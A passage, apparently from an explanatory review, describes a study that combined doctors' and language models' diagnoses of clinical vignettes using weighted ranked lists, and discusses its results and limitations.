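Confidence scores mattered here, as they do for any pair of voters. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time without confidence scores and 72.2% with both members' scores. Accounting for the categories each member tended to confuse raised accuracy to 74.8%.

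### Doctors and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and language models, a more open-ended task. The study used 2,133 written descriptions of patients from an online platform, along with 40,762 sets of diagnoses by doctors, more than half of whom were still in training. Each doctor could give one diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

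The combiner worked in four steps:

1. Software matched each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease counted as one answer.
2. A first-ranked diagnosis scored 1 point, a second-ranked one 1/2, a third-ranked one 1/3, and so on.
3. The software multiplied these points by a weight for the doctor or model that gave the diagnosis. Each model had its own weight, while all the doctors shared one.
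4. It added up the points for each diagnosis and ranked the totals.

Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with the cases divided differently.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding one doctor's answers improved all five. The fifth model was less accurate than the average doctor, yet it generally improved the doctors' results slightly. The best model helped the doctors most, so accuracy still mattered alongside complementarity.

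This happened because doctors and models often missed different diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, so a doctor could supply the correct diagnosis in at least a tenth of all cases for every model. When a doctor missed the correct diagnosis, the models named it in 31% to 51% of cases. Two models were also more likely to agree on a wrong diagnosis than a doctor and a model were.

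The task made it easier for a weak member to help. The vocabulary contains over 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers rarely coincide and outvote a right one. A list of five also has room for an extra diagnosis without removing the best diagnosis. The results for the models alone fit this explanation, since the five models together beat each individual model when the correct diagnosis could be anywhere in the top five, but only about equalled the best model when the correct diagnosis had to be first.

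Zöller and colleagues warn that the gains would probably be smaller in a clinic, because the platform chose cases partly for their educational value and so may have left out many simple ones. The models are also old. Newer ones are much more capable, which widens the accuracy gap and leaves fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct, so they would need different weights.

The study also doesn't show that doctors would make better diagnoses after reading a model's list. The doctors never saw the models' answers, so they weren't influenced by them, and the combiner could use the differences between the doctors' errors and the models'. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people saw the advice before deciding. A person can notice things that a fixed rule ignores, as the people classifying birds may have done, but can also overrule a better adviser. On the hotel reviews,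 a fixed rule with well-chosen weights would have followed the AI unless evidence showed that the person was more likely to be right.
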